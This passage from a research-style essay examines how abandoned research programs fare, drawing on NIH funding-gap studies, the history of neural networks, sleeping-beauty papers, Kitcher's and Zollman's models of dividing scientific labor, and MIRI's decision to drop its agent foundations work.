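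The temporary cuts had lasting effects on individual researchers' funding and output. These effects fell on researchers who had not won a grant recently and so were more likely to need new money soon. Those with recent grants could wait until the field's budget recovered.

### Gaps in funding

Even a short delay in funding can break up a laboratory. The standard research grant of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, is called an R01. It usually runs for four or five years, after which the lead scientist can apply to renew it. The money for a successful renewal sometimes arrives late because reviews are slow or Congress has not passed a budget. According to Good Science Project's *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding*, more than 20% of successful renewals between 2005 and 2018 came after a funding gap of more than 30 days.

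Tham (2023) found that interrupted laboratories halved their spending over the period from three months before the delay to one year after it, and cut it by more than 90% in the worst month. Most of the reduction was in payments to employees.

In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) used tax records to track those employees. They compared people in laboratories with a funding gap of more than 30 days with people in laboratories whose renewal came through on time. In laboratories with only one R01, a gap raised the chance that someone would no longer be working in the United States by 3 percentage points, or 40%, which implies an increase from about 7.5% to 10.5%.

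According to *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, about half of those additional people appear to have left the country for good, and they were 90% less likely to publish in a given year. The effects were larger for graduate students and postdocs. Those who stayed and found work earned 20% less than people in laboratories without a funding gap, so they were not generally moving to better jobs.

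All of these grants were eventually renewed, so reviewers had judged the work worth continuing, but a funding gap of weeks or months still ended some people's research careers. Good Science Project notes that in laboratories with a second NIH grant, employees' jobs did not change at all after an interruption, presumably because the laboratories could move money from one grant to another.

The US grant terminations of 2025 were more severe, because the government took money away instead of delaying it. Michigan Public's *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science* (2026) describes the Harvard laboratory of Sean Eddy, a computational biologist who lost his funding. By May 2026 he was one of the last people left in a laboratory that had had more than a dozen a little over a year earlier. This is only one laboratory, so it may not be typical, and its former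 members may have found research jobs elsewhere. But if late grants can drive people out of research, terminations probably did so at least as much, especially where a laboratory lost all its grants at once and had no other money.

### When an institution changes its mind

The economists chose these events so that the quality of the research could not explain what followed. An institution that changes strategy voluntarily, however, has usually formed some opinion of the work. Suppose a program publishes 100 papers a year but is running out of good problems, and its output would soon have dropped to 70 anyway. If losing its funder reduces that by 15%, output falls to about 60. The funder's withdrawal then accounts for only about ten of the 40 papers lost each year.

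The decline after a voluntary change of strategy is therefore likely to be larger than the natural experiments suggest, but the institution is likely to have caused a smaller share of it. If the institution judged correctly, the papers that were never written would also have been worth less than average.

How much this matters depends on why the institution stopped. FTX's collapse had nothing to do with the research its charitable fund supported, so the effects on its grantees should resemble those in the natural experiments fairly closely. DeepMind's decision on sparse autoencoders is at the other extreme, because it followed from the research results. MIRI's decision to drop agent foundations is in between, because its leaders doubted the program's prospects but reported no flaw in it.

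Because the researchers are still alive, the damage should be smaller, provided they keep working on the subject. In *Superstar Extinction*, the coauthors' output fell even though most had not written with the star for years, so a leading researcher seems to be valuable to a field well beyond the current team. If so, a researcher who changes employers does less harm than one who changes subjects. Geoffrey Irving kept working on debate as he changed jobs, whereas Paul Christiano's move from amplification to a harder problem may have been more like the loss of a star.

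After star scientists died, outsiders apparently entered their fields because they no longer had to challenge an eminent defender of the old approach. But a living founder who announces that the program is unlikely to succeed can discourage newcomers, because the warning comes from the person who knows it best. Some will disagree and see an opportunity, but others will reasonably look for a different subject.

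The surge of newcomers after star scientists died is the finding least likely to apply to an abandoned research program. Small fields have fewer outsiders to draw on, whereas American medical schools had more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015. The NIH also kept funding research on the dead scientists' topics, and the number of grants behind newcomers' work in those subfields rose by about 12%. When an institution abandons a program, the money often goes too, and newcomers may not arrive unless someone recruits them, as Abram Demski did for his work on tiling.

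Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to other kinds of research. They expect insiders to take over when research needs expensive, specialized equipment, because outsiders can't easily get access to it. They think fields where people work alone or in very small groups may change more easily. If so, outsiders should find it easier to enter agent foundations, which requires little equipment, than to continue an experiment on a company's most capable models. The economists also leave open whether their findings apply to industrial research, which would include most of OpenAI's work.

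The findings about money should carry over better, at least in direction, because researchers need a salary whether or not their funder was right to leave. Many independent alignment researchers are like a laboratory with a single grant, as Demski was after MIRI's team dispersed. A planned withdrawal can do less harm than a late grant if the institution gives enough notice. But people who left laboratories whose NIH funding was interrupted and found other work in the United States usually earned less, whereas an AI researcher who gives up on an abandoned alignment program can probably earn more at a technology company, which makes such researchers easier to lose and more expensive to bring back.

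## Can a program come back after decades of neglect?

Neural networks are the best-known research program to have recovered after losing its sponsors and most of its researchers. A neural network is a set of simple units joined by connections whose strengths, called weights, can be adjusted. Programmers train it on examples, adjusting the weights until it produces the right outputs, rather than writing rules for it as they did for expert systems. Almost all of today's AI works this way, but in the 1970s most American AI researchers thought the approach was finished, and many thought so again around 2000.

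### The Navy's perceptron

In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, introduced a learning machine called the perceptron. In the laboratory's magazine, he promised a machine that would identify its surroundings "without any human training or control" (Rosenblatt, 1958). According to Smithsonian Magazine, the *New York Times* covered it under the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". The hardware version, the Mark I, received images through a grid of 400 light sensors. The Office of Naval Research paid for much of the work, and the cover of the *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) has a Navy contract number.

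A perceptron adds up its weighted inputs and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. If it fails to fire when it should, the training rule raises the weights of the active inputs, and if it fires by mistake, the rule lowers them. If any set of weights can do the task, this rule will find one after a finite number of corrections. Rosenblatt's critics asked how often such weights exist.

### Why one layer is not enough

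Imagine a stairway light with a switch at each end. The light should be on when exactly one switch is up, a pattern that logicians call "exclusive or", or XOR. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be 1 for a switch that is up and 0 for one that is down. A single unit fires when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ is greater than its threshold *θ*, so it needs weights that satisfy four conditions:

- both switches down, light off: 0 ≤ *θ*
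- only the first up, light on: *w*₁ > *θ*
- only the second up, light on: *w*₂ > *θ*
- both up, light off: *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *θ*

Adding the second and third conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*θ*. The first condition requires that *θ* is not negative, so 2*θ* is at least as large as *θ*, and *w*₁ + *w*₂ must be greater than *θ*. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no weights will work.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons* in 1969. People usually remember it for this example, but its main argument concerned harder problems. The Mark I had a layer of units with fixed wiring between its sensors and its output, and one such unit that responds only when both switches are up is enough to solve XOR. Minsky and Papert therefore asked how much of the picture each unit would have to be connected to. Telling whether the number of lit points is odd or even requires at least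 one unit connected to every point, which on the Mark I means all 400 sensors. Telling whether a figure is all in one piece requires units with more and more connections as the picture grows. A perceptron was supposed to combine many small local observations, which are not enough for these tasks.

Adding a layer of trainable units removes the difficulty in principle. For the stairway light, one unit fires if at least one switch is up, another fires if both are, and the output unit fires if the first does and the second doesn't. Researchers knew this in the 1960s, but nobody had a good method for training the units in the middle. Minsky and Papert expected the extension to more layers to be "sterile", though they presented this as an intuition for others to confirm or reject, not as a theorem.

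### How the argument ended

Support for neural networks was already declining when the book came out. At Stanford, Bernard Widrow's group had moved from neural networks to adaptive filters. At the nearby Stanford Research Institute, the builders of a learning machine called Minos had turned to symbolic AI and were working on a robot that planned with symbols and logic. According to KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall*, an anonymous online history, a Navy research official recalled that the Pentagon's research agency gave symbolic AI far more money than the Navy gave Rosenblatt. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

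The most detailed account comes from the sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who interviewed many of the participants. His *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) argues that the controversy over neural networks closed in the late 1960s and reopened in the late 1980s, and that technical superiority did not close it. On his account, scientists can always interpret a result in more than one way, so a dispute ends when one side has gathered more allies, money and institutions than the other can match. After that, "time runs against the losers", because new work takes the winners' view for granted. *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996) applies this argument to *Perceptrons*. People took the book's proofs to mean that they had to abandon neural networks, and Olazaran attributes that interpretation to the rise of symbolic AI as an institution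 with its own money and authority.

Olazaran argues persuasively that, because the mathematics did not cover the step from one layer to many, something else must have convinced people to take it. His broader argument about technical merit is less persuasive. He took from other sociologists the principle that an approach's superiority results from the end of a controversy and therefore can't cause it. He started with this conclusion rather than finding it in the archives. There were good technical reasons for doubt in 1969. Nobody could train the middle layers, and a commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that networks of a useful size would probably have needed an unaffordable amount of silicon. A funder could reasonably have spent the money elsewhere, but nobody had a good reason to tell everyone else to stop.

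Papert had some sympathy with his accusers. In The Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, he admits that there was some hostility behind the book. He and Minsky had thought that neural networks were using up money and effort that belonged elsewhere. But he also mocks the standard history as a fairy tale about two daughters of cybernetics, one natural and one artificial.

### The people who stayed

Many of those who kept going were far from the main American AI laboratories. Teuvo Kohonen worked in Finland, and Shun'ichi Amari and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan. In 1980 Fukushima described a layered network that detected the same small patterns anywhere in an image, a forerunner of the networks that later brought the approach back into favor. The physicist John Hopfield drew in other physicists with a 1982 paper that treated memory like a magnet settling into a stable state.

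In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation, the missing method for training the middle layers. They replaced units that are either on or off with units whose output changes smoothly. They could then use calculus to find how a small change in any weight affects the final error, working back from the output one layer at a time. Training adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A network trained this way can learn XOR. Paul Werbos had described the idea in a 1974 thesis that hardly anyone noticed.

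The revival lasted about a decade. At Bell Labs, Yann LeCun's group built a network that read handwritten amounts on checks, and by the late 1990s it was reading more than a tenth of US checks. But AT&T, the parent company of Bell Labs, split up in 1996, and the project broke up too. Most machine learning researchers preferred newer methods that had cleaner theory and were easier to train on the small datasets of the time.

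In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a nonprofit that links scientists at different universities, agreed to fund a program on neural computation led by Hinton at the University of Toronto. Its members included LeCun and Yoshua Bengio of Montreal. By most accounts the program cost only a few hundred thousand dollars a year. The proposal from Heinz von Foerster's cybernetics laboratory that the National Science Foundation rejected in 1972 would have cost about $1 million a year in 2004 dollars. CIFAR's program was cheap because its members already had university salaries, so the money mainly paid for meetings and for some students and visitors. The program also gave its members an audience at a time when reviewers elsewhere tended to reject their papers.

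In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues showed that they could train a network with many layers by preparing one layer at a time. They and their allies had never left the field, but they increasingly called it "deep learning", partly because the name "neural networks" put reviewers off.

### Loyalty or cheaper computing?

The turning point came in 2012, when Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network in a competition to recognize objects in photographs. The training set had about 1.2 million images in a thousand categories. Allowed five guesses per image, their network was wrong about 15% of the time and the runner-up about 26%. Within a few years nearly everyone working on computer vision had switched to neural networks.

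The method was mostly old. The network had a layout like LeCun's and learned by backpropagation, with a few new tricks, and it didn't need the layer-by-layer preparation of 2006. Training took five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games. If the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every two years, the same money bought about 1/8,000 as much in 1986. The same training run would then have taken more than a century, so researchers could not have produced this result in 1986, however loyal they were to the program.

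The data also came from outsiders. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had built the ImageNet image collection to help computer vision in general, not to vindicate neural networks. Neural networks were also succeeding outside Canada. In 2010, Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland set a record on handwritten digits with plain backpropagation and a graphics card.

But the competition had already run in 2010 and 2011, when anyone could buy the same graphics cards and download the same images, and the winners had used other methods. Krizhevsky's team had years of practice with details such as how large the starting weights should be, and much of what they had learned was tacit. Some of that practice came from working with a smaller set of labeled images that CIFAR had helped pay for and that is still named after it.

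Cheaper computing and more data probably determined the decade in which neural networks could succeed, while the persistence of some researchers affected who achieved that success and perhaps brought it forward by a few years. If they had all quit in 2000, backpropagation would still have been in the textbooks, and someone would eventually have tried it on a graphics card. Persistence mattered more in the first lean period, because better hardware would have been little use without a way to train the middle layers. Even then, the fact that more than one person found backpropagation suggests that someone would eventually have discovered it anyway.

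Neural networks therefore came back after decades of unpopularity, but never after a period in which nobody worked on them.

### The programs that nobody writes about

Historians study neural networks because they succeeded, which makes persistence look like better advice than it is. If 100 abandoned programs each kept a few loyal researchers and five eventually recovered, someone who studied only those five would find loyal researchers every time and might conclude that loyalty works, even though it failed in the other 95 cases. Doug Lenat worked on Cyc for almost forty years without getting the result he expected. The American Society for Cybernetics also persisted, but cybernetics has not had a revival like the one neural networks had in 2012.

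Nobody has a complete list of abandoned programs, so the rate of recovery is unknown. A nearly complete list does exist for individual papers. Bibliometricians call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if it attracts little notice for years and then suddenly becomes popular. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) looked for them among 22.4 million natural and social science papers published over more than a century.

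Earlier studies had chosen cutoffs, such as a minimum number of years asleep, and found few cases. Ke and colleagues instead gave every paper a score. Draw a straight line from the number of citations in the year of publication up to the number in the paper's best year. Let *ℓₜ* be the height of that line *t* years after publication and *cₜ* the citations that the paper actually received that year. The score is

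*B* = Σ (*ℓₜ* − *cₜ*) / max(1, *cₜ*),

added up from publication to the best year. A paper whose citations climb steadily along the line scores 0. If it gets no citations for four years and then 20 in the next, the line passes through 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20, the gaps are 0, 5, 10, 15 and 0, and *B* is 30. Two citations in each of the last three quiet years would reduce this to 12, because early attention shrinks the gap and also increases the number that divides it. A paper that gets its 20 citations only after forty silent years scores 390.

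Ke and colleagues found a continuous range of scores, with no gap between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties, and concluded that the phenomenon is "not exceptional". That is true of mild cases. The top 1% of papers begins at a score of only 33, which the four-year sleeper in the example would narrowly miss. Long sleeps are much rarer. The forty-year sleeper would be in the top 1,000, which begins at 318 and includes about one in 22,000 cited papers. The odds for old papers are somewhat better than that, since many papers in the sample were too recent to have slept that long. The odds would be worse if the sample included the 12.8 million papers that nobody had cited, which make up more than a third of the database.

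The odds of revival also get worse with time. Van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, summarizes an earlier study of his in which a deeply neglected paper's chance of awakening fell rapidly as the neglect continued. The length of the wait mattered less for papers that had kept a small readership. If programs behave similarly, a handful of people who keep citing and using the work may do a lot to preserve its chances of revival, even if they make little progress.

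The papers that did awaken were usually revived by researchers in other fields. Among the 1,000 highest scorers, about 80% got at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines. Citations to a 1958 recipe for graphite oxide rose sharply in 2007, soon after physicists had isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to data, the origin of a standard statistical method, didn't awaken until 2002. Both papers described methods that outsiders could use without joining the original research program, or even knowing that there had been one. Reviving a method is much easier than reviving a program, and a burst of citations to an old method doesn't mean that anyone has taken up its author's other problems.

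### AI as a source of labor

One supporter of MIRI's agent foundations team wanted somebody to keep the research ready until AI could help with it. This was a bet like waiting for faster hardware, and in mathematics AI can now provide that help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics problems, and says the model has already helped solve long-standing open problems. Mowshowitz's November newsletter, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), mentions news of a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, obtained with Claude, but leaves the details for the following week.

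An abandoned theory can now draw on AI labor that was unavailable to Rosenblatt and von Foerster. An AI system can read an old literature in an afternoon, fill the gaps in a proof and check the result. But an abandoned theory lacks what the Riemann hypothesis had, which was a precise statement and 167 years of evidence that it mattered. *anaguma's Shortform*, a thread of short posts on LessWrong, describes a similar case in fluid dynamics, where people had also chosen the question long before an AI answered it. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said OpenAI researchers had told him that a model had proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down in finite time under a smooth outside force. He and a colleague had already spent a year on the problem, with AI help, and had Lean proofs of related results.

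Agent foundations has a few questions like that, such as whether the tiling theorem still holds without unlimited knowledge. But much of the work is a search for the right definitions of agency, trust and alignment, and Lean can't check whether a definition is good. The good regulator theorem would have passed Lean's checks even though "model" means almost nothing in it.

### Can AI pick the right ideas?

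Someone also has to decide which neglected ideas deserve the labor. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether AI models can judge research proposals in AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, all for experiments rather than theory. Experienced researchers scored them, argued about their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. The test used only the 92 pairs of proposals where the scorers were confident and saw a large difference in quality. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the scorers' preference 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

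With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so even the best model may have been little better than chance. It got 69% right on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, but only about four right of the 18 in which they answered the same one. Baig and colleagues suspect that in those 18 cases models give too much weight to how well a proposal fits the question. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance, because the humans spent roughly ten minutes on each proposal and the model did little reasoning and couldn't search the web. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

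AI does much better once somebody has chosen the problem. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight problems from AI research and measured how much computing they needed to match the best human expert's score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found the same split in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

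*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. Given the literature up to 2025, models matched research communities on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. The difference may come from the scoring, which compares the models' proposals with what those communities published in 2026. A good approach that nobody else tried would count as a miss.

*TASTE* is also limited as a test of judgment about orphaned programs, because it measures only agreement with today's researchers, and only on proposals where those researchers agree with one another. A model that agreed perfectly with the AI researchers of 1970 would have advised against neural networks. Even a score of 100% would not show that a model could recognize a program its field had been wrong to abandon.

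Poor judgment about which theories are worth reviving would limit a large search for lost ideas. If ten of 1,000 neglected theories are worth reviving, a judge who is right about any one of them 60% of the time will pick out six of the good theories and 396 of the bad ones. Even a human expert with 77% accuracy would pick out about eight good ones and 228 bad ones. It may be better to have AI agents work on many of the theories for a few weeks each without judging them first, now that the agents' time is cheap. That helps most where results can be scored numerically. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) proposes building more tests with numerical scores for safety research, though people would still have to decide which scores are worth improving.

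For now, AI systems are better described as help for the people who take over a research program than as replacements for them. This help strengthens the case for keeping a few people who know the subject, but it does little for a program if nobody is left who can say which of its questions mattered.

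## When is it right to stop, and when should someone else continue?

An institution can be right to abandon a program even when the whole field would be wrong to abandon it. If every laboratory compares the same two programs on the same evidence and sensibly picks the better one, nobody is left working on the other.

*The Division of Cognitive Labor*, by the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990), illustrates the danger with an invented example from the history of chemistry. Most chemists once explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that burning things were supposed to give off. Suppose that on the morning of 23 April 1787 the evidence favored phlogiston over Lavoisier's new chemistry by 51 to 49, and that an experiment at noon reversed the figures. Perfectly rational chemists would all change sides on hearing the result. Each would be right to switch, but the whole profession would then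 be working on a single theory because of a two-point difference in the evidence.

Laudan's distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it doesn't remove the difficulty. Kitcher points out that someone who only wants to end up with true beliefs should normally pursue the likelier theory as well as accept it. Working on the less likely theory makes sense only for someone who considers what everyone else is working on.

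### Ten researchers and two programs

Kitcher gives each program a return function, which is its chance of success if a certain number of people work on it. Suppose ten researchers have to choose between programs A and B, only one of which can be right. With *n* people on A and *m* on B, the chances of success are

A: 0.6(1 − 0.5ⁿ)

B: 0.3(1 − 0.5ᵐ)

The first person on either program realizes half of its potential, and each additional person adds half of what remains. Since the two programs can't both be right, the field's chance of success is the sum of their chances. In the last column, B's potential is only 0.02.

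| People on A | People on B | Field's chance if B's potential is 0.3 | Field's chance if it is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| 9 | 1 | 74.9% | 60.9% |
| 8 | 2 | 82.3% | 61.3% |
| 7 | 3 | 85.8% | 61.3% |
| 6 | 4 | 87.2% | 60.9% |
| 5 | 5 | 87.2% | 60.1% |

Program A is better than B for any given number of people, so researchers who compare only the programs will all choose A. But the tenth person on A adds less than a tenth of a percentage point, while the same person would add 15 points working alone on B. The field does best with six people on A and four on B, or with five on each.

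Now suppose the field has a deadline and B is slow, which cuts B's potential to 0.02. The best split, by a narrow margin, is now seven researchers on A and three on B. It beats putting everyone on A by only 1.3 points, and a single researcher on B would provide 0.9 of those.

For return functions of this shape, *p*(1 − e⁻ᵏⁿ), Kitcher shows that a field of *N* people should divide if

ln(*p*_A / *p*_B) < *kN*,

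where *k* measures how quickly a program responds to extra people. In the example *kN* is 6.9. The left side is 0.7 without the deadline and 3.4 with it, so a division is worthwhile either way, though with the deadline hardly anything depends on it.

An institution that is thinking of leaving should therefore find out who else is working on the program. In the example without a deadline, B's chance drops from 29% to 28% when the fifth person leaves and from 15% to zero when the last one does. Google DeepMind could move away from sparse autoencoders at little risk to the field because dozens of people elsewhere were working on them. By contrast, within months of the agent foundations team's departure from MIRI, Abram Demski knew of nobody else still working on tiling. When a founding institution is the only one working on a program, its decision to stop effectively ends the work unless it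 finds a successor.

Kitcher also argues that ambition can spread researchers across programs when pure devotion to truth does not. Suppose there is a prize for success, and everyone on the winning program has an equal chance of getting it. With all ten researchers on A, each has a 6% chance. Anyone who moves to B alone has a 15% chance, so somebody will move. Once seven are on A and three on B, nobody gains by switching, and the field's chance of success is 86%, close to the best possible. With the deadline, however, the first person on B would have only a 1% chance of the prize. Nobody motivated by the prize will move, although the field would do slightly better if three people did. A program in that position depends on people who care about it for other reasons, and on someone willing to pay them.

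These results assume that the first few people achieve the most. Kitcher also considers programs that achieve little until they have a critical mass of people. If a program needs ten people to reach its full potential, his formula gives a lone researcher less than 3% of it. Moving one person from A to B would then lower the field's chance of success from 60% to 59%, even with B's potential at 0.3, and the best plan is to put everyone on A. Kitcher notes that a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once may succeed where a single defector can't. Superalignment was probably this kind of program because it needed computing power, whereas two or three people can do useful work on tiling.

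### When everyone hears the same bad news

Kitcher assumes that researchers know each program's chances, but in practice they have to estimate them from results, which a program produces only while someone works on it. The philosopher Kevin Zollman published a model of this problem in 2007 and extended it in 2010. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the model with an example of doctors choosing between two drugs.

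The old drug works half the time. The new one works 50.1% of the time, but the doctors know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse than the old one. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever drug she thinks is better. She then revises her opinion using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with. On average, the new drug cures 501 patients in 1,000, but by chance it will cure fewer than 500 about 46% of the time. If all the doctors see several bad batches at once, they may all go back to the old drug. They then collect no more data on the new one, so they don't discover the mistake.

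Zollman found that groups in which each doctor heard from only two neighbors were slower to agree but more likely to settle on the better drug. Unlucky results took longer to spread, so other doctors kept testing in the meantime. The 2010 version, in which the doctors consider every possible success rate instead of two, gave the same result. It also showed that strong initial opinions could serve the same purpose as isolation, since stubborn doctors keep testing after a run of bad results. But many groups that were both stubborn and isolated still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that a field needs diversity only temporarily.

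Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with a wider range of numbers and found that isolation helps only when there are few researchers, they collect little data at a time, and the two options are almost equally good. With ten doctors and a new drug that works 51% of the time, the isolated groups' advantage was under two percentage points, and at 52.5% it vanished. With 100 doctors and the original drug, the isolated groups always chose correctly, and the fully connected groups did so 99.1% of the time. But the isolated groups took an average of 1,977 rounds to agree, compared with 20 for the connected groups.

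A small orphaned program may well meet those conditions. Agent foundations has few researchers and hardly any data for deciding which of two approaches is better. However, Rosenstock and colleagues warn that nobody knows which real communities resemble which model. They also point out that it is odd to respond to a shortage of data by sharing less of it. A better remedy is for some researchers to keep exploring the option that looks worse, or for everyone to demand more evidence before dropping it. The model is therefore a poor defense of secrecy like MIRI's, but it does give researchers who have read all the discouraging results a reason to continue.

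### The bacterial theory of ulcers

Zollman's historical example was the stomach ulcer. From the nineteenth century, some doctors suspected bacteria and others blamed acid. In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, published a study of more than 1,000 people in which he found no bacteria in the stomach, but he had used a stain that doesn't show the relevant bacteria well. Doctors concentrated on treating acid until the 1980s, when Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* causes most ulcers. Zollman argued that one misleading study had persuaded too many people too quickly.

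Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, tested this account by searching papers from the decade before Palmer's study. Of 162 papers in English on the causes of ulcers, 145 mentioned acid, while only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those four discussed the idea in any detail. The search was limited to one database, whose automatic labels may have missed some papers, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. Doctors had already abandoned the bacterial theory before Palmer's study. Early claims to have found the responsible microbe had failed to replicate, an operation that reduced acid seemed to work, and many doctors had come to blame stress.

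The ulcer story is therefore not an example of Zollman's effect, and Radomski and colleagues doubt that anyone will easily find one. It fits Kitcher's problem better, because hardly anyone was working on the program that turned out to be right. Two researchers had warned about the stain before Palmer used it, and he cited them. But there was no active group of bacterial researchers, who would have had every reason to repeat the warning.

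John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, was one of a few people who did continue. He began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with great success, but he couldn't get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him. A researcher can continue the work alone, but other researchers benefit only if they are willing to look at the results.

### MIRI's deadline

MIRI's reasoning relied on a deadline both times it gave up a research program. When it dropped its secret program in 2020, MIRI quoted Nate Soares's argument that alignment researchers are working under a deadline and should give up a project that moves too slowly for one with a real chance of finishing in time. Soares and many others still had some hope for the underlying theory, but a rescue attempt would have taken time away from looking for a better plan.

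In its *Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI (2024) applied similar reasoning to the whole field, which it thought very unlikely to solve alignment in time. In a fall 2023 poll, most of its researchers gave forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. The median forecast was nine years, though one researcher said 52.

The basic argument is sound, because a program that needs thirty years is no use to people who have ten. But in Kitcher's model, a deadline counts against B only if it reduces B's potential by a larger proportion than A's. Suppose it cut both programs' potential to a tenth, from 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.06 and 0.03. The field would be in serious trouble, but the best split of its researchers would not change. So pessimism about alignment research in general is not a reason to drop agent foundations.

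MIRI's leaders also expected more from policy work than from research, but that was a reason for MIRI to change course, not for everyone to drop agent foundations. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed with the new priorities in a footnote to the strategy update. She wrote that research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term, and suggested using its experience in agent foundations to develop theory that regulators could use.

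### How certain is the deadline?

Nobody knows how long a research program has before AI transforms civilization. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that people should plan for a wide range of dates instead of adopting a short or a long forecast. His median date is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He puts the chance that it happens within five years at about one in five, so a project that needs five years keeps about 80% of its expected value.

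Suppose program B needs twelve years. On Ord's forecast, it has about an even chance of getting them, so the deadline cuts its potential from 0.3 to 0.15. The best split is then six and four, which beats putting everyone on A by 13 points, ten times the gain in the earlier deadline example. B's potential would fall to 0.02 only if the chance of having enough time were one in fifteen.

A commenter on Ord's essay gives a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years. At those odds, even a five-year project might lose half its value. The commenter also thinks most people should concentrate on scenarios where automation comes early, because these are more dangerous, fewer people will have had time to work on them, and it is easier to plan for a world that still looks like today's. Work aimed at early scenarios also usually remains useful in later ones, while the reverse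 is less often true. In a later interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord accepted that such work has special advantages but still rejected blanket advice to do nothing else.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, formerly of MIRI, writes in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* that people trying to prevent a catastrophe put too much effort into plans that help only if AGI comes within ten years. Benson-Tilsen says that Demski, his partner in that dialogue, largely agrees with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast. So Demski kept working on tiling without expecting to have decades for it. Now that AI can do much of the mathematics, a program that once needed twelve years might need far fewer. That weakens the deadline argument less than one might hope, because the same progress brings the deadline closer and speeds up the rival programs.

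### Could the leaders all be wrong in the same way?

MIRI's pessimism rested partly on how little anyone had achieved. A commenter on MIRI's strategy update replied that perhaps only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. If fifteen people with different ideas all fail, the problem is probably very hard, but if they all started from the same mistaken assumption, their failures are little more evidence than a single failure would be. The commenter compared them to late nineteenth-century physicists, whose assumption of absolute rest kept them looking for the ether for decades and made progress look impossible until Einstein dropped it.

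Another commenter had been arguing with MIRI since 2011, when it seemed overconfident that it could solve alignment quickly, and now suspected it was overconfident about how hard the problem was. Having once underestimated the difficulty doesn't prove that MIRI now overestimates it, but it is a reason to treat a figure like 0.02 as uncertain.

The objection also applies to the people who stayed. Demski and several of the others learned the subject at MIRI and presumably share many of its leaders' assumptions. If the main worry is shared error, the field has more to gain from newcomers with different ideas, like those who entered fields after star scientists died, than from the same team continuing. The first commenter asked for more people to develop their own angles, not for MIRI to keep its old program.

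### What does it cost to keep a few people?

Assigning a few researchers to the abandoned program protects against such mistakes at little loss, if the larger program can spare them. In the deadline example, moving three of the ten from A to B lowers A's chance by only 0.4 points. The field gains 1.3 points overall if the pessimists are right that B's potential is 0.02, and 26 points if it is still 0.3. The funding required can also be small. Demski needed about 2% of MIRI's 2020 spending for a year's work.

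But A can spare three people only because the example assumes that extra researchers soon add little. Suppose each additional person realizes a tenth of a program's remaining potential instead of half. With all ten researchers on A, the chance of success is then 39%. With the deadline, moving three of them to B lowers the field's chance to 32%. Even without the deadline, the best split, eight and two, raises the chance by less than one percentage point. This possible loss is the strongest objection to preserving orphaned programs in a field short of good people. Nobody has measured how much each extra researcher adds in AI alignment, and people who disagree about whether to preserve a program may be disagreeing about whether the more popular programs still need its staff.

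In a separate model of rival theories, Kitcher identifies another reason not to divide a field. A divided field may take longer to act on the right theory than a united one that happened to choose correctly. If acting soon is valuable enough, the field should gamble on the likelier theory and unite behind it.

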